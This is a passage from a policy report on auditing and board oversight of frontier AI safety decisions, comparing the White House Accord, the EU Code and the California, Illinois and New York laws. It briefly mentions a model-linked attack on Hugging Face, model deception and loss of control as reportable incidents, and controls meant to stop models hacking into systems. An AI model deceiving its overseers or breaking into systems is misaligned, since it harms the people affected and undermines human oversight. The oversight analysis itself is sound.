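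| Who sees a critical finding? | Managers, who decide what to pass on | Directors and managers at the same time |

Having the board appoint the auditor does less to make the auditor independent when the directors are not independent themselves. At OpenAI, three of the five likely members of the Safety and Security Committee also sit on the board of the company they oversee. At a company with a controlling founder, the committee members who hired the auditor would owe their seats to the founder, whose decisions the auditor might criticise.

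Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. The trustees had not used this right by August 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Even unused, the right can still encourage managers to write a careful report, but it gives the trustees no independent information.

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by taking no payment for risk assessments, as its *Featured Research* explains, though companies give it access and free use of their models. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months. But a company that dislikes a report can stop inviting METR in. An accounting firm can lose a client in the same way, but a public company must still have its accounts audited, whereas nothing obliged OpenAI to replace METR.

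Personal connections matter too. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. The project became a separate organisation in 2023, and Christiano joined the committee only after METR had published its report on the Hugging Face attack. There is no sign that the connection affected METR's work, but an auditor would normally disclose it so that readers could judge for themselves.

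The company also needs a procedure for handling adverse audit findings. In the audit reports that Gomez and colleagues describe, each finding has a severity rating, a recommendation, a response from managers, and a named person who must fix the problem by a certain date. The auditor later checks whether that person has done so. Managers may have good reasons to reject a recommendation, but the directors should see the finding in the auditor's own words beside the managers' response.

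In the public version, the company should be able to remove details that would help an attacker, but not the conclusion, and the auditor should be free to say whether the missing text mattered. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with such a statement covering all four companies.

As a last protection, AI companies could disclose any change of safety auditor and any serious disagreement that came before it, as American public companies must when they replace a financial auditor. This would make it harder to dismiss a critical auditor quietly.

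### Auditing without agreed criteria

The main objection to these proposals is that an auditor needs a standard to audit against. Schuett found no established method for auditing frontier AI and warned that any new one might soon be out of date. In its early years, METR said that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It had worked under confidentiality agreements with no right to disclose its findings, and nobody had formally expected its work to influence a release.

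The objection became more pressing in September 2026, when leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that calls for outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. An audit firm could also help design a company's safeguards and then report favourably on them.

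Desai proposes minimum qualifications for auditors, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties, and outside checks on audit quality. She also wants every report to state what the auditor did not examine. The gap in the accord is real, although her firm sells this kind of assessment and would probably gain from such rules.

Some standards are beginning to appear. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, has joined with the company AIUC to combine SOC 2, an established examination of security and related controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. The combination could help a business judge whether an AI product is reliable enough to buy. It would not necessarily reveal whether the developer's directors had seen a worrying test result before they allowed a launch.

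Bad standards could also do harm. Schuett mentions a concern from research on financial auditing that being seen to have an audit can matter more to an organisation's reputation than the auditor's work. A certificate for a narrow set of controls might reassure directors who should keep asking questions.

The lack of agreed criteria is a much better argument against certifying a model as safe than against auditing a decision. An auditor does not need a theory of AI risk to find out whether a launch was approved, whether the committee received every test result, or whether staff met a deadline. The company's own rules can serve as the standard, provided they are specific enough for an auditor to tell whether they were broken. An auditor cannot check compliance with a rule that managers "may" consult a committee, because managers comply whether they consult it or not. If the rule is that every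 member must receive the full test results three days before the vote, the auditor can compare the date each member received them with the date of the vote.

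## Which laws and agreements now require committees, records or audits?

By December 2026, six companies had promised the White House that an independent board committee would oversee their safety controls, and Illinois had passed a law requiring annual outside audits from 2028. The strictest terms on records are in a European code of practice, whose signatories agree to describe how they decided to go ahead with a model. Neither these measures nor the California and New York laws require a committee to record its votes or its members' objections, or a board to approve a release.

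| | White House Accord | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Six companies that signed | Companies that signed, for their most capable models | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds as California | Similar thresholds |
| What must the board do? | An independent committee oversees controls and hears from auditors | A board committee or other independent body oversees risk | Directors receive staff reports of danger every quarter | No committee required | No committee required |
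| What must the company record? | Nothing specified | Key decisions on risk, and how it decided to proceed | Its safety framework, and the full text of anything it redacts, for five years | The same, plus the full audit report | Its safety framework and a disclosure statement |
| Who checks from outside? | An external auditor or evaluator | Outside model evaluators, with exceptions | Nobody, but the company must describe its use of outside assessors | An independent auditor, every year | Nobody |
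| When does it apply? | Auditor by 31 December 2026; committees "aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 | Legal duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | From 1 January 2027 |
| What happens on a breach? | No stated penalty | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

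### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, which sets out four layers of control:

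- internal controls that monitor what models can do and stop them from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and has any faults repaired
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company repairs the faults they find

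The fourth layer could do the most to narrow the gap between what managers and directors know. The auditors report to the committee, so a bad finding can reach it without going through the managers responsible for the fault. The committee oversees controls, but the accord gives it no stated power over release decisions.

The auditor's task is also narrow. Under the accord, the auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are meant to do. If a company designs a filter to stop 80% of dangerous requests and it does, the auditor could report that the filter works without considering whether 80% is enough.

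Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method. The accord also doesn't specify how often the committee must meet, whether it must keep minutes, or what makes a director independent. The lack of a definition of independence matters most at Meta and xAI, because their founders control who sits on the board.

The government and the companies set some deadlines on 3 December. According to a Reuters story on CNA (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by that January date to review compliance with the accord.

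If a company forms a new committee that first meets in late January, managers will already have hired the auditor who is supposed to report to it. OpenAI and Anthropic can avoid this problem because their existing safety committees could choose the auditor in December. Even then, they would be hiring the auditor a month before the minimum standards are due.

The accord is voluntary, and Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Competitors have a motive to expose each other's failures, but they cannot read each other's board papers, and they may prefer to keep quiet about a weakness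 they share.

The companies promised to meet regularly to agree on standards. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that this could raise antitrust concerns, and noted that plaintiffs had already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. A company's lawyers might therefore advise it to say little at those meetings.

Breaking the accord could still have legal consequences, because California prohibits developers from making materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. If a company falsely announced that it had hired an auditor, the state could penalise it for the announcement but not for failing to hire one.

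### The European code and the law behind it

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" in the EU to test those models, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules.

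The Act does not specify how a company should divide responsibility for these tasks. Much of that detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can choose to sign the Code and rely on it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that do not sign have to show this in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules below, and Meta declined to sign.

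Commitment 8 of that chapter covers who is responsible for systemic risk. It distinguishes four jobs, and a company can satisfy the commitment by assigning them as follows:

- **Oversight** goes to a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another independent body.
- **Ownership** of the risk goes to the executives who run research and products.
- **Support and monitoring** go to a different executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run the business that creates the risk.
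- **Assurance** that the process works goes to someone such as a head of internal audit, who reports to the overseers.

This is close to the Three Lines Model, with a board committee above it, and is firmer than the American laws, which leave the arrangement to each company. But the Code allows other arrangements that suit a company's structure. It also mentions internal and external auditors only "if available", so a company with no internal audit team could argue that it still complies.

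Commitment 8 also asks companies to give the people who hold these jobs enough staff, money and information. If OpenAI counts its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) as an overseer under Commitment 8, European regulators could reasonably ask why the committee has no known staff of its own. Companies must let employees challenge decisions about risk and not retaliate against those who report concerns to the authorities.

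The Code calls for independent evaluators to test a model in addition to the company's own testers. These evaluators do not review the directors' decisions. The two main exceptions to this testing are when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, and when the company searched early for qualified evaluators but found none. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a serious search.

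The Code requires companies to keep track of the "key decisions" in their assessment of systemic risk and to keep documents about each model for at least ten years. By the time they put a model on the market, they must also give the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why they consider the risks acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework contains the same two requirements.

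The report must also describe how the company decided to go ahead, including whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. A careful company could list the people who decided, the evidence they saw and the objections they rejected, but another could write only that senior leaders had reviewed the results and approved the release. The Code does not require a vote count or a summary of dissent, so the AI Office would have to request them.

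### What California requires directors to see

California's SB 53 was the first American law on frontier AI safety. The governor had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required annual audits, in 2024. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives SB 53's starting date as 1 January 2026.

California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company reviews test results and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also describe the company's use of outside assessors and its "internal governance practices", which the company chooses itself.

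The law's employee protections require a large developer to give staff who work on critical safety risks a way to report anonymously that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or breaking the law. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except for any officer or director accused in a report.

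This is the only known rule in the three state laws that requires companies to tell directors bad news even when managers don't want to. It would have helped the OpenAI board of 2023, which learned of several problems by chance. But the directors may not hear the news for up to a quarter. If an engineer at the invented company reported, ten days before a launch, that the testers had used weak tools, the company could lawfully wait until after the launch to tell the directors.

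OpenAI's structure may create another gap, because the duty is to inform the developer's directors, and the developer is probably OpenAI Group. Two SSC members, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, are only observers on that company's board, so the law may guarantee these reports to the rest of the SSC but not to them.

The protection covers disclosures to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to fix the problem. It doesn't mention staff at other AI companies. One of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 had discussed safety commitments with such staff. If an employee who qualifies shows in court that the report probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee even without the report.

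SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It does not require managers to tell the directors. The definition of an incident is narrow. A loss of control counts if it kills or injures someone, and deception by a model counts only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether the attack on Hugging Face, which injured nobody, would qualify.

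Lawmakers weakened the bill before passing it. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and made assessments of models for internal use confidential. Developers now send summaries of those assessments to the state, normally every three months, and the public cannot request them.

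Crowell & Moring reported in October 2026 that California had new laws creating a process for validating AI auditors. The bills on this subject were SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct. Neither bill, as introduced, required developers to hire an auditor. The bills would help determine who is qualified to audit, which the White House Accord leaves open.

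### Illinois's annual audit and New York's filing

Illinois copied much of California's law and added a requirement for independent audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification. The vote on the bill was 52 to 5 in the state senate and 110 to 0 in the house, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it in July 2026.

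The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers, from 1 January 2028, to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have complied with its rules on safety frameworks, which include following their own framework. The auditor must have experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier AI safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by bringing in specialists. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the audit's result.

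The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. These limits protect secrets but could make it harder for the auditor to compare, for example, a board summary with the raw test results.

The report must state whether the company has substantially complied and explain any material deviations. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have enough power to carry out the framework. The company must publish a redacted version within 30 days of receiving the report and keep the full version for as long as the model is in use, plus five years.

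These audits of how AI companies make safety decisions could be the first that an American law requires. If a company's framework says that a committee must approve high-risk models, the auditor will have to look for those approvals. But the law does not require the company to keep minutes, so the auditor may have none to read.

The law also does not specify who inside the company hires the auditor or receives the report, so the managers under examination could do both. It requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards", but experts have not yet agreed on standards for frontier AI. The requirement starts in 2028, so they have about a year to do so.

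Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York requires an equivalent audit. It puts the maximum penalty in Illinois at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois also has stricter incident reporting rules than California, requiring developers to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred.

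New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers must publish their safety protocols, as in California. They must also file a disclosure statement with a state office before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York. They must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. Illinois has a similar filing rule from 2027. The filing gives the state a contact after a failure, but it does not show how the company decides on a release.

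### No required vote, dissent or approval

The invented company whose model completed 57 test attacks, against a limit of 60, could meet most of these requirements. Suppose its chief executive telephones three of the five directors before the meeting. The board committee then approves the launch, as the company's framework requires, and the minutes record only that the members discussed safety. California would have no obvious violation to punish. An Illinois auditor could report that the company had substantially complied, perhaps with a recommendation to keep better minutes. Under the White House Accord, all the controls would be operating as intended.

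The European rules would be the hardest for the company, because it would have to explain to the AI Office why the risk was acceptable. It would struggle to do so honestly without mentioning the uncertainty in the score, though it could easily leave out the telephone calls.

None of the five instruments matches the FDA's rule that medical ethics boards must record the number of votes on each side and summarise disputed issues. Lawmakers therefore require more detailed records from a hospital committee that reviews a small drug trial than from a committee that decides on a model able to help with weapons or cyberattacks. Delaware's duty of oversight does not require these records either.

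State laws in California and Illinois allow penalties for a developer that breaks its own published framework, so a company that promised board approval for every high-risk release would have to obtain it. This also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, because only a company that commits to a vote risks a penalty for skipping it.

Companies can also put their stricter promises in a different document from the one that explains how they comply with the law. OpenAI explains how it meets California and EU law in its Frontier Governance Framework, but the board's power to reverse a launch appears in its Preparedness Framework. If California treats only the first as the framework required by SB 53, a breach of the second might not be punishable under that law, unless the company made misleading statements about it.

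The penalties are small for companies of this size. For a developer that just reaches the $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue. A company with $20 billion in revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The maximum European fine for the same company would be $600 million, which is more likely to affect a decision to delay a launch. The state penalties apply to each violation, so they could add up, and the damage to a company's reputation from a public lawsuit could be worse than the fine. But only the attorney general can sue for these penalties in California and Illinois. Members of the public have to sue under other laws, such as the computer-fraud law behind a class action over the Hugging Face attack that Duball mentions.

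SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. This exception could matter as governments buy more AI.

### Binding rules or company design?

The main argument for binding rules is that companies can change voluntary ones when they become burdensome. Anthropic's current safety policy, for example, narrows a commitment to pause that was in its first. A law applies to competitors too, so a company that spends two weeks on a proper review doesn't lose that time to a rival that skips it. California's lawmakers also found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all reported consistently or in enough detail.

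Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues for going further. Duball quotes him as saying that the risks will fall only with "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers, because the public bears the harm from their unsafe decisions. Liability spares lawmakers from having to know which committee works best, because a company that expected to pay for the harm would have its own reason to find out. But liability works poorly for the largest harms, since a company cannot pay damages that exceed what it owns.

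One argument for letting companies design their own oversight is that their structures differ. OpenAI has a nonprofit parent, Anthropic has a trust that elects directors, and Meta and xAI have controlling founders. A law requiring every company to have an independent board committee might add little at Meta and duplicate the SSC at OpenAI. AI also changes quickly. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in a congressional report on AI, according to Duball. A detailed rule on committees could also become obsolete, and companies would have to keep obeying it until lawmakers agreed on a replacement.

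Trump defended self-policing by saying that the models are very complex and hard for outsiders to get into. That is a better argument against having officials judge a model than against requiring a company to record who judged it. Mark Zuckerberg called the accord a start, and its text says it "may make sense to codify these steps" later.

Much of the disagreement concerns who should sit on a committee and what standard it should apply. The companies' objections are strongest on those questions and weaker on rules about records. A law could let each company choose its own decision-makers but require it to name them in its framework, record their votes and objections, and show the record to the annual auditor. This would add perhaps a page of minutes for each decision, and the requirement would not become outdated when the models changed. Companies would have a reason to write less candid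 minutes, however, so the law would need to keep the full record confidential, as Illinois already does for unredacted audit reports in the state's possession.

Any such rule would probably come from a state first. Crowell & Moring reported that Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, which covers risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation. But Trump still opposed federal legislation in September 2026, and Congress had tried to override state AI laws. California's law does not apply where it conflicts with federal law, so a weak federal rule could leave companies with fewer duties than they have now.
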